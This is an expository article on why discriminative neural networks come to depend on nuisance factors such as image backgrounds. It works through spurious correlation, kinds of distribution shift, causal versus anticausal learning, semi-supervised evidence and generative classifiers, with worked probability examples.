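# Why discriminative neural networks overfit to nuisance factors: causal and anticausal learning and distribution shift

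## Nuisance factors, causal direction and kinds of distribution shift

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, to one of a fixed set of labels. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples and usually classify new examples of the same kind well. Their accuracy often drops when something incidental changes, such as the background of a photograph, the position of a digit on the page, or the hospital that prepared a tissue slide. These nuisance factors affect the input but should not affect the prediction. Researchers disagree about why networks come to depend on them and what to do about it. Some blame training networks to predict labels directly from inputs, with no model of how the inputs came about. Others blame the details of training. Some argue that the right remedy depends on what causes what in the data, while others doubt that knowing the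 causes helps much in practice.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem with a bird classifier. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land to make a dataset called Waterbirds. In its 4,795 training images, about 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and about 95% of the landbirds have land. A ResNet50 image network trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but only 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing, on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

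The average accuracy hides the failure because birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water, and Sagawa and colleagues weight the test average by those training proportions. Misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land would lower the average by less than half a percentage point. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images.

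The association between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A feature with such a correlation is a shortcut if a model uses it to predict. The bird's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label stays the same across the settings considered. Ordinary photographs cause the same problem as these artificial images of pasted birds. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that recognition software detected cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach.

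Current models still have the problem. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, gave the Waterbirds test to Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles both images and text, without training it on the dataset. Even when told to ignore the background, it scored 70.6% on the worst combination, against 86.5% overall. They also trained a ResNet50 with the 240 pattern-breaking images removed, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Accuracy that far below 50% suggests that the background usually influenced the prediction more than the bird did. The effect is milder with everyday objects. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared photographs of objects next to things they usually appear with (a dog with a frisbee) and things they rarely appear with (a dog with a spoon). They found gaps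 of 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points across five families of vision models. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

The bird network is a discriminative classifier, a model trained to give the probability of the label $y$ given the input $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$, directly. The ordinary way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which sets the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the average loss on the training set as small as possible:

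$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is on one example. The formula does not distinguish the bird from the background, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the average loss.

A generative classifier works from the other end. It is a model of the input given each label, $p(x \mid y)$: what pictures of waterbirds look like, and what pictures of landbirds look like. Bayes' rule turns that into a prediction:

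$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the label is. The denominator $p(x)$ is the same for every label, so comparing labels requires only the numerator. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds such classifiers from modern image and text generators. For each candidate label, the classifier estimates the probability of the input given that label, multiplies it by $p(y)$, and chooses the label with the largest product.

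In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds, and the background is water for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. If someone can see only that the background is water, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the bird is a waterbird as $\frac{0.95 \times 0.23}{0.95 \times 0.23 + 0.05 \times 0.77} \approx 0.85$. A discriminative model of the same data would aim for the same probability, but it would have to model different quantities to get there.

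### Two failures under one name

The phrase "overfitting to nuisance factors" comes from Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020). Their paper, *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, argues that discriminative networks rely on the observed data without accounting for the process that generated it. Its first example uses MNIST, a standard dataset of centred handwritten digits. A network trained on these images misclassifies digits that are shifted vertically or horizontally. Adding digits shifted along one axis to the training set made the network better at handling shifts along that axis but worse at handling shifts along the other.

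Networks fail on Waterbirds and centred MNIST for different reasons. In Waterbirds, the background correlates with the label during training, and the network relies on this correlation, which then disappears at test time. In centred MNIST, the nuisance factor is position, which cannot correlate with anything because every digit is in the same place. The network fails on digits elsewhere in the image because the training data contains no examples of them. "Overfitting" is a loose word for either failure, because it usually means doing badly on fresh examples from the same source as the training data.

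Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, make the distinction exact. Let $z$ be a feature that plays no part in determining the label, with probability $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in the test data. Diversity shift, their name for unseen values, counts only the set $\mathcal{S}$ of values that occur in one dataset and not in the other. Correlation shift counts the set $\mathcal{T}$ of values that occur in both:

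$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\, q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If $z$ is position, and every training digit is centred while every test digit is off centre, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. For the background in Waterbirds, diversity shift is 0 because water and land both occur in training. Correlation shift is about 0.35 because each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land in the test set.

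The literature often does not distinguish between the two. For example, Li and colleagues use "spurious features" both for gender in a set of celebrity portraits, where it correlates with hair colour, and for staining artefacts that differ at a hospital absent from the training data. Ye and colleagues complain that earlier work tends to study one failure and neglect the other. Their experiments suggest that this is a problem, because most of the special training methods they tried beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. So good results on moved digits are, by themselves, only weak evidence that a method would work on Waterbirds.

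### Causes, effects and the direction of prediction

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held fixed, would change the probabilities of B. Forcing a variable to a value is called an intervention, and it differs from observing that value. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the difference with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Both genes predict the trait well as long as nobody intervenes. Gene A causes the trait, so switching it off reduces the trait. Switching off gene B has no effect on the trait, because the two are correlated only through a confounder, a third variable that influences both.

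In the causal graph for the bird pictures, the kind of bird and the background each have an arrow into the image, but there is no arrow between them. Any correlation between them must come from outside the graph, in this case from the team that pasted the pictures together. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe two ways such correlations arise in real data. The first is confounding. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book reviews also get more "helpful" votes, then positive sentiment will correlate with helpfulness because both depend on the type of product. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then genre will correlate with rating in the dataset even if it does not outside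 it.

The same paper formalizes the requirement that a nuisance factor should not affect a predictor's output. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if the nuisance factor had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$. A bird classifier with this property would give the same answer for a gull on a beach as for the same gull in a bamboo forest.

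*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) brought into machine learning the distinction between predicting effects from causes and predicting causes from effects. In causal learning, the input causes the label. The paper's example is splicing, the cutting and rejoining of a gene's RNA copy. The genome sequence determines where the cuts fall, and the model predicts the cuts from the sequence. In anticausal learning, the label causes the input. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image, and the classifier must recover the 7 from the image. Much of what the paper concludes from this distinction depends on the independence of mechanism and input, the assumption that the process turning cause into effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause.

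Text tasks can also be causal or anticausal. Veitch and colleagues treat predicting helpfulness votes from a product review as causal, since people read the review and then vote. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is anticausal, since the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes what they write. For less obvious cases, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) offers a test. Whichever of the input and label came first is typically the cause, provided that someone produced the other from it. The same task can therefore be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were collected. Predicting a writer's intention from text is anticausal if writers state their intention and then write, but causal if other people read the finished text and guess the intention.

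The causal direction is also ambiguous in image classification, the main testing ground for the dispute. Schölkopf et al. and Zhang et al. treat the label as a cause of the image, while Ye et al. and Roder and Schweighofer treat the image's content as determining the label, as when an annotator names what is in a photograph. Both can be correct, because the label may record what a writer intended or what an onlooker judged the image to show. A claim that holds only for anticausal problems therefore does not necessarily apply to every image dataset.

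### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a model is used on. The table lists the kinds that matter most here. Its medical examples follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), and its example about books follows Veitch and colleagues.

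| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease is more common at the new hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Changed nuisance-label correlation | How strongly the nuisance factor goes with the label | The causal arrows and $p(y)$ | Book reviews, upbeat and well liked, are rare in training and common in use |
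| Changed mechanism | The process that turns cause into effect | The distribution of the cause | A new scanner produces a different image of the same disease |

The small Bayes example shows why label shift matters to a classifier. If half of all birds were waterbirds instead of 23%, and each kind appeared on its usual background as often as before, a water background would indicate a waterbird with probability 0.95 instead of 0.85. The distribution of pictures for each kind of bird would stay the same, but the correct value of $p(y \mid x)$ would change.

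Waterbirds has almost no label shift, since waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set. The correlation between bird type and background does change. Based on the image counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 85% of the training birds on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those on land. In the test set, the figure is 22% on both backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the type of bird.

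If we described this change only in terms of $x$ and $y$, it would belong to the same class as the new scanner, because in both cases $p(x \mid y)$ changes and $p(y)$ does not. The moved digits would also belong to that class, although the process that generates an image from a digit and a position has not changed. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which this confusion does harm. A model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital, and its developers reweight the training examples to match the new patients. This does not help, because the second hospital uses different monitors and the developers needed to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change at once, so few shifts fit neatly into one row of the table.

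### Accuracy measures and benchmarks

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution, such as slides from a new hospital. Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, is the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples, with one group for each combination of label and nuisance factor. It is useful when the correlation between label and nuisance factor changes, because a model that relies on a shortcut will do badly in the groups where the shortcut misleads, and this lowers the score however rare those groups are.

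The average accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues and Roder and Schweighofer report for Waterbirds are not comparable. Sagawa and colleagues weight their 97.3% by the training proportions, so it estimates in-distribution accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted accuracy on the test set, which has many more pattern-breaking images than the training set.

Six datasets recur in the evidence, including Waterbirds (described above) and CelebA. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the nuisance factor is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

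Three more datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of realistic shifts. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The test patches come from a hospital absent from the training set. Hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain their slides, so the dataset mainly tests for failure on unseen values. FMoW contains satellite images, each labelled with one of 62 types of building or land use. Models are trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, and each model is scored by its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. This mixes the two failures, since the years are new while the regions are familiar but unequally represented, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

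CivilComments, also in WILDS, contains 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. The nuisance factor is whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, because classifiers tend to associate some of these mentions with toxicity. MNLI, or MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The nuisance factor is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which is strongly correlated with contradiction in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues divide MNLI into six groups. The smallest, entailments whose second sentence contains one of those words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

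## Why predicting causes differs from predicting effects

There are two ways to factorise the joint distribution of a cause $c$ and an effect $e$:

$$p(c, e) = p(c)\, p(e \mid c) = p(e)\, p(c \mid e)$$

The factorisations $p(c)\, p(e \mid c)$ and $p(e)\, p(c \mid e)$ are both always correct, but only the first follows the order in which the data are generated. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with weather stations, where altitude is a cause of temperature. Austrian and Swiss stations probably sit at different altitudes, so $p(c)$ differs between the two countries, but $p(e \mid c)$ should be similar because the same physics makes high places colder in both. In the second factorisation, both parts would differ. The countries would have different temperature distributions $p(e)$, and $p(c \mid e)$ would change too, because the likely altitude of a station that averages 5°C depends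 on how many stations each country has at each height.

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) generalise from cases like this. They consider one cause and one effect with no confounder, and assume independence of mechanism and input, meaning that knowing $p(c)$ gives no information about $p(e \mid c)$ and changing one does not change the other. The assumption is plausible for RNA splicing, since the cell's splicing machinery probably works similarly across species with different genomes. It is less plausible when someone has fitted the cause to the mechanism. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classroom, where a questioner who knows the respondent may adjust the questions, which then carry information about the answers.

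Even where the assumption holds, it generally fails in the reverse direction, so $p(e)$ carries information about $p(c \mid e)$. Suppose that $c$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and that $e = c^2$. The probability that $e$ is at most $t$ is the probability that $c$ is at most $\sqrt{t}$, which is $\sqrt{t}$. The square root is also the function that recovers the cause from the effect, so someone who had seen many effects but no causes could plot the effects' cumulative distribution and have the rule for inferring causes. Seeing only causes would reveal nothing about the squaring.

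This example is simple because the cause is uniform. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe a more general result for increasing functions that map the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. If the density of the cause is uncorrelated with the slope of the function, then the density of the effect is correlated with the slope of the inverse, unless the function is the identity. This is because effects concentrate where the function is flat, and the inverse is steep there.

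Noise makes the backward rule depend on the distribution of the cause as well. Schölkopf and colleagues use the case $x = y + \text{noise}$, with $y$ and the noise both uniform. If $y$ runs from 0 to 10 and the noise from −1 to 1, the forward rule is that the average $x$ for a given $y$ is $y$. Going backwards, the best guess for $y$ is $x$ when $x$ lies between 1 and 9. At $x = 10.5$, however, $y$ must lie between 9.5 and 10, so the best guess is 9.75. If $y$ ran from 0 to 20 instead, the best guess at $x = 10.5$ would be 10.5, but the forward rule would be the same.

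### What stays fixed when the data change

In causal learning the input is the cause, so the mechanism is $p(y \mid x)$. If the distribution of inputs changes, there is no reason to expect $p(y \mid x)$ to change with it, and the result is covariate shift. In anticausal learning the label is the cause, so the mechanism is $p(x \mid y)$. If some labels become more or less common, $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, and the result is label shift.

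Label shift can change $p(y \mid x)$ a great deal. Suppose an illness produces a certain sign in 90% of sick people, and 10% of healthy people also have it. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the probability that a patient with the sign is sick is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

In a screening programme where only 10% are sick, it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

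The illness and the sign are the same as before. A discriminative classifier trained in the clinic would still output 0.9 in the screening programme, which would be badly overconfident.

This is why Schölkopf and colleagues advise modelling $p(x \mid y)$ first in anticausal problems. That part of the model carries over, and Bayes' rule combines it with the new label frequencies $p'(y)$:

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p'(y)}{\sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p'(k)}$$

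The sum runs over the possible labels $k$. The advice is a weaker argument for generative classifiers than it looks, though, because a discriminative one can also be corrected. The correction multiplies each output by the ratio of the new label frequency to the old, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the patient with the sign, "sick" gets $0.9 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.18$ and "healthy" gets $0.1 \times 0.9/0.5 = 0.18$, so the corrected probability of illness is 0.5, as it should be. This requires accurate probabilities from the original classifier and knowledge of both sets of label frequencies, but not a model of the input.

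Whichever model one uses, the correction depends on getting the causal direction right. If the numbers stay the same but $x$ is an exposure that causes the illness, 90% of exposed people fall ill, and so do 10% of the unexposed. When the share of people exposed falls from 50% to 10%, the share who are ill falls from 50% to 18%, but an exposed person still has a 90% chance of illness. Someone who saw the illness become rarer and applied the label-shift correction would wrongly lower that chance to about 66%.

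The opposite mistake is to assume covariate shift in an anticausal problem. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) points out that when something external alters the inputs, assuming covariate shift implicitly treats every input as a cause of the label. Suppose the clinic buys new equipment that picks up the sign in 30% of healthy people instead of 10%. This changes both the distribution of inputs and $p(y \mid x)$. If half the patients are sick, a patient with the sign is now sick with probability 0.75.

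In practice a developer may have only unlabelled new inputs. If the mechanism has not changed, these can be enough to estimate the new label frequencies. When a fraction $q$ of patients have the sign, the share who are sick is $(q - 0.1)/0.8$, so a frequency of 18% implies that 10% are sick. But new equipment could also change $q$, and the developer cannot tell the two explanations apart from $q$ alone. Schölkopf and colleagues offer some ways to tell which part has changed, but all of them need further assumptions, such as noise of a particular shape. They also caution that a trained model may need to change even if $p(y \mid x)$ is fixed, because training on limited data may favour a simple function that fits well where the old inputs were common and poorly where the new ones are.

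### Testing the asymmetry with unlabelled data

The argument has a consequence for semi-supervised learning that is easier to test than the assumption behind it. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, and the unlabelled inputs improve only the estimate of $p(x)$. They should not help in a causal problem, where $p(x)$ contains no information about $p(y \mid x)$. They may help in an anticausal problem such as digit recognition, because handwritten 1s and 7s tend to form separate clusters, and a method that finds the clusters needs only a few labels to identify which digit each one represents. Unlabelled inputs may also help when a confounder links the input to the label.

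Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against results that other researchers had already published, sorting the datasets by causal direction themselves.

| Published results | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classification benchmarks, with 100 labelled examples each | 1 dataset, no significant gain | Gains on most |
| 26 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with six base classifiers | 3 datasets, no significant gain | Gains on several |
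| 31 regression datasets (predicting a number instead of a class) | 9 datasets, usually little gain ($p = 0.6523$) | 7 datasets, lower error on all ($p = 0.0156$) |

These results fit the prediction, but they are not strong evidence for it. The table has only 13 causal datasets. The sorting was subjective, with a dataset counted as causal if the relation seemed mainly causal, and almost half of the regression datasets fell into neither column. The test on nine datasets did not detect a benefit ($p = 0.6523$), but this does not show that there is none. The $p$-value of 0.0156 is the smallest that this two-sided test can give with seven datasets, and it resulted from all seven improving.

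Another problem with the eight benchmarks is that some of the semi-supervised methods had access to the test inputs during training, which might help regardless of causal direction. These methods were also not extensions of the methods they were compared with. The UCI comparison avoids both problems. It compares each classifier with and without self-training, in which the classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on its own labels.

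Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale with language tasks. Across 55 published results on causal tasks, such as summarisation and parsing, unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points. Across 50 results on anticausal tasks, such as inferring a reviewer's sentiment, the average improvement was 1.70 points ($p = 0.011$ for the difference). But the standard deviation for the causal tasks was 4.23 points, so unlabelled data often changed performance on them, for better or worse. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias and note that researchers may have put more work into some tasks than others.

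They then tested domain adaptation, which here means using a small labelled dataset from a new domain to adjust a model trained on an old one. If the mechanism carries over to the new domain, this should work better in the causal direction. The average gain was 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points on 11 anticausal ones ($p = 0.023$). This test is less clean than the one with unlabelled data, because the gain also depends on how much accuracy the unadapted model had lost there.

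To control the causal direction, Jin and colleagues paired English sentences with versions in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They made one side the effect by adding random noise to it. They scored the models in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. Unlabelled data added 38 points in both anticausal tasks but only 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. The anticausal models started lower, at about 8 points compared with 17 to 19, but finished at about 46 compared with 21, so their lower starting point does not fully explain their larger gain. Part of the difference probably comes from the design, because the causal models had to reproduce text that contained random noise, which limits how well any model can score.

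The same paper includes a more direct test of independence. If $p(c)$ and $p(e \mid c)$ share no information, describing them separately should take no more space than describing them together. Separate descriptions of $p(e)$ and $p(c \mid e)$ may repeat information. Jin and colleagues used language models to compress translated texts for which they knew the original language. The causal order gave the shorter description in five of six datasets, the exception being French originals with English translations. For English originals with Spanish translations, the causal order took 2,080 kilobits and the reverse order took 2,427.

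Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, proved a version of the claim for models whose distributions have a known form. Their measure is excess risk, the amount by which a predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples from the same distribution, excess risk shrinks in proportion to

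$$\frac{k}{m} \ \text{ in causal learning} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k' + 1}{m + n} \ \text{ in anticausal learning}$$

where $k$ is the number of values the input can take and $k'$ the number of values the label can take. Unlabelled examples are useless in the first case and, in the long run, as good as labelled ones in the second.

The theorem assumes that the cause's parameters are unrelated to the mechanism's, and it cannot show that this holds for real data. It also requires the unlabelled inputs to determine the parameters of every class, which they often do not. In the medical example, data from unlabelled patients show only how common the sign is, and many combinations of prevalence and error rates would produce the same frequency. Even when inputs form clear clusters, matching each cluster to its class requires some labels.

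Unlabelled data might also help in the causal direction without contradicting the argument. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, note that researchers usually judge success by average loss. Knowing $p(x)$ does not improve the best prediction for any particular $x$, but it does show which inputs are common. A model too simple to be accurate on every input can then be fitted to do best on the common ones, which lowers its average loss. It is therefore too strong to say that unlabelled data cannot improve accuracy. A small gain on a causal dataset does not refute the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

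### Inputs that contain both causes and effects

Many real inputs fit neither category. A doctor predicting a disease has risk factors such as age and smoking, which may cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. The paper on the conditional cluster assumption extends the argument to this case. Write $x_C$ for the causes and $x_E$ for the effects. The data then come about in the order

$$p(x_C, y, x_E) = p(x_C)\, p(y \mid x_C)\, p(x_E \mid y, x_C)$$

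By independence, $p(x_C)$ contains no information about the other two factors, which are all we need to predict $y$ from the full input. Unlabelled patients can therefore help only through $p(x_E \mid x_C)$, the way symptoms vary among people with the same risk factors. If 60-year-old smokers fall into two groups with clearly different test results, the groups may correspond to the sick and the healthy. Clustering all patients on all features could instead separate the old from the young.

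Von Kügelgen and colleagues built several methods on this idea and tested them on two medical datasets, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients in each run. One method fits a separate function from causes to effects for each class and assigns each unlabelled patient to the class whose function fits better. Its accuracy was 65.9% on diabetes and 71.9% on heart disease, compared with 62.6% and 52.6% for ordinary logistic regression. On heart disease, however, a standard semi-supervised method that ignored the causal structure reached 74.6%, and two of the causally motivated methods did slightly worse than logistic regression. The causal analysis shows where the useful information is, but a method also needs suitable assumptions about the shape of the data to use it.

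Separating causes from effects also helps when populations differ. *Semi-Generative Modelling* proposes modelling $p(y, x_E \mid x_C)$ without modelling $p(x_C)$. Such a model stays valid in a region where more people smoke, provided smoking leads to disease and disease to symptoms in the same way there. It can still learn from unlabelled patients. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen argue more generally that the conditional distribution of a variable given its causes should be invariant, and that there is no reason to expect this of other conditionals.

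*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends semi-supervised learning to arbitrary causal graphs, including those with features that are neither causes nor effects of the label but share an effect with it. The method uses both labelled and unlabelled data to fit a generative model that follows the causal graph, then trains a classifier on artificial labelled examples generated by that model. Like the other methods here, it needs someone to supply the graph.

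### Inverting a mechanism by search

Changes in label frequency make anticausal learning difficult. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that it is also difficult because a simple mechanism can have an inverse that is hard to learn. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no known algorithm for an ordinary computer can efficiently recover them from their product. The function $x + \sin(x)$ is easy to compute, but its inverse can't be written in terms of elementary functions. In many physical problems, a tiny error in the measured effect leads to a large error in the inferred cause.

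Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that networks do anticausal tasks like digit recognition very well, and they give several reasons. Some inverses are no harder than the mechanism itself. A classifier also has to recover only the digit, not the full state of the writer's brain. Most importantly, with enough data a network can approximate even a complicated inverse on inputs like those in the training set. Their argument is about inputs outside that range. A physical law holds for causes nobody has tried yet, so a model that has captured the law may extend to them, but there is no similar reason to expect this of a network that learned to map effects directly to causes.

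They propose searching over possible causes and checking each one with a forward model. To classify a photograph of a cat, one could realistically render a large library of 3D objects from all angles until an image matched the photograph, then return the name of the object. This always works in principle for a known, deterministic mechanism $f$ with finitely many possible causes, because trying every cause $c$ either finds one for which $f(c)$ equals the observed effect or shows that the effect has no valid cause. Trying everything would take far too long for photographs, so an ordinary classifier would suggest promising candidates for the forward model to test. Physicists similarly infer the masses of colliding black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing them with the recorded signal.

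Kilbertus and colleagues overstate their case when they say that such a procedure "cannot be fooled", because the search finds a cause that would produce the image, which need not be the cause that did. If a hasty 7 and a 1 can look the same, an exact match does not show which the writer meant, and one also has to consider how common each is. The guarantee also depends on a correct forward model, which someone would first have to learn for natural photographs. All the experiments the paper uses as support are other people's.

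Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, supply some of the missing theory and experiments. They ask how a model that has seen penguins only in snow could recognise one in a desert, when it has seen deserts with other animals. They suppose that an image is a function $f$ of separate sets of variables, such as $z_1$ for the animal and $z_2$ for the background. In the simplest version, the animal and the background make separate contributions to the image that add up. This amounts to a condition on the derivatives of the forward model:

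$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_1\, \partial z_2} = 0$$

A designer can build this into a decoder, the network that produces an image from the variables, and it then holds for combinations that never occurred in training. An encoder, which goes directly from the image to the variables, must satisfy a condition that is much harder to build in. Brady and colleagues prove that when an image has far more pixels than underlying variables, the inverse of a well-behaved $f$ can have almost any first and second derivatives at a given point. The inverse has structure only along the surface that possible images form, and the training data leave out the part of this surface with penguins in deserts.

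In experiments with photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained from scratch generally did badly on unseen combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Suitably constrained decoders did significantly better without extra data when combined with search or with training on newly generated combinations. The theory applies to images that decompose in roughly this way. Its general version allows limited interactions between the parts, but it is unclear how well this version describes ordinary photographs, which often contain shadows and objects hidden behind others.

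### What the asymmetry leaves out

The penguin example has a background in it, but the original argument does not. Schölkopf and colleagues consider only an input and a label and rule out confounders, so there is nothing in their model that could correlate with the label and mislead a classifier. Adding a background $z$ shows what is missing:

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_z p(x \mid y, z)\, p(z \mid y)$$

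Between the Waterbirds training and test sets, $p(x \mid y, z)$ stays the same and $p(z \mid y)$ changes. So $p(x \mid y)$ changes too, although it is supposed to be the stable part of an anticausal problem.

Correcting for label frequency does almost nothing here, because waterbirds are about equally common in the training and test sets. After the correction, the predicted probability of a waterbird given only a water background would still be 0.84, while the correct probability for the test set is 0.22. Modelling $p(x \mid y)$ first does not solve the problem either, because a generative classifier fitted to the training images would learn that pictures of waterbirds usually contain water.

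The asymmetry also does not explain why a network would rely on the background when the bird is visible and predicts the label more reliably. One possible explanation is that a model needs a separate variable for factors like the background, as in the deep CAMA model of Zhang and colleagues, and discriminative networks lack one. Another is that ordinary training tends to make the network rely on the background even though it could have learned to use the bird.

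## The view that classifiers fail because they ignore how data are generated

Zhang and colleagues start from the anticausal setting, in which the label $Y$ causes the input $X$, and add two more causes of $X$. $M$ stands for the factors that someone could change without changing the label. $Z$ stands for all the other causes, which nobody can change in the given application. For a handwritten digit, $Y$ is the digit, $M$ includes its position and rotation, and $Z$ includes the writer's style. In a medical application, genetic causes would usually belong to $Z$ because they are hard to change.

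In this graph, a change to the input is a valid perturbation, and therefore a fair test, if it results from an intervention on $M$ while $Y$ and $Z$ keep their original values. Moving a 7 across the page is valid, however far it moves, but redrawing it as a 1 is not, because that changes the correct answer.

An intervention on $M$ does not alter the process by which $Y$, $Z$ and $M$ together produce $X$. Zhang and colleagues call this modularity, and it is a close relative of the independence of mechanism and input. To see why it matters for prediction, we can write the correct $p(y \mid x)$ in terms of the graph:

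$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y) \iint p(x \mid y, z, m)\, p(z)\, p(m)\, dz\, dm$$

If someone starts moving the digits around, $p(m)$ changes and everything else on the right-hand side stays the same. A model with a separate part for each factor could keep most of what it has learned and adjust only the part for $p(m)$. A discriminative network learns the left-hand side as a single function, so no part of it corresponds to $p(m)$, and a change in $M$ can make the whole function wrong. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it applies even to a network that has learned the correct $p(y \mid x)$ for the training data.

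Zhang and colleagues think that more varied training data is only a partial remedy, since nobody can list every manipulation in advance. They point out that a child who has learned what an elephant is can recognise one in a photograph under any lighting, and attribute this to causal reasoning. But experience might explain the difference between the child and the digit network without any causal reasoning, since the child has also watched many other objects move through light and shadow, while the network has seen only centred digits.

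### How the label and the nuisance factor become dependent

In the graph, $Y$ and $M$ are independent, so knowing which digit someone wrote tells us nothing about its rotation. Once we see the image, they become dependent, because the digit and the rotation must together account for it.

Suppose a dataset contains only sixes and nines, equally common, and a fraction $r$ of each went through the scanner upside down. An image that looks like a 9 is either an upright 9 or an inverted 6. The probability that it is a 9 is

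$$\frac{0.5\,(1 - r)}{0.5\,(1 - r) + 0.5\,r} = 1 - r$$

If an image looks like a 9 and we learn that the page was upside down, the digit must be a 6. If 5% of the pages in one batch are upside down, an image that looks like a 9 is a 9 with probability 0.95. If 90% of the pages in the next batch are upside down, that probability falls to 0.1. A classifier fitted to the first batch would get about 90% of the second batch wrong, although the digits, the handwriting and the effect of turning a page have not changed. As in Waterbirds, correcting for label frequency would not help.

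A model with an explicit variable for rotation could recover by learning that $r$ had risen, but it would need evidence of this. Unlabelled sixes and nines provide none, because half of the images look like nines whatever $r$ is. Adding fours to the dataset would help, since an inverted 4 does not look like any upright digit. Unlabelled data can therefore reveal a manipulation only if the manipulation's effects differ from those of a change in the labels.

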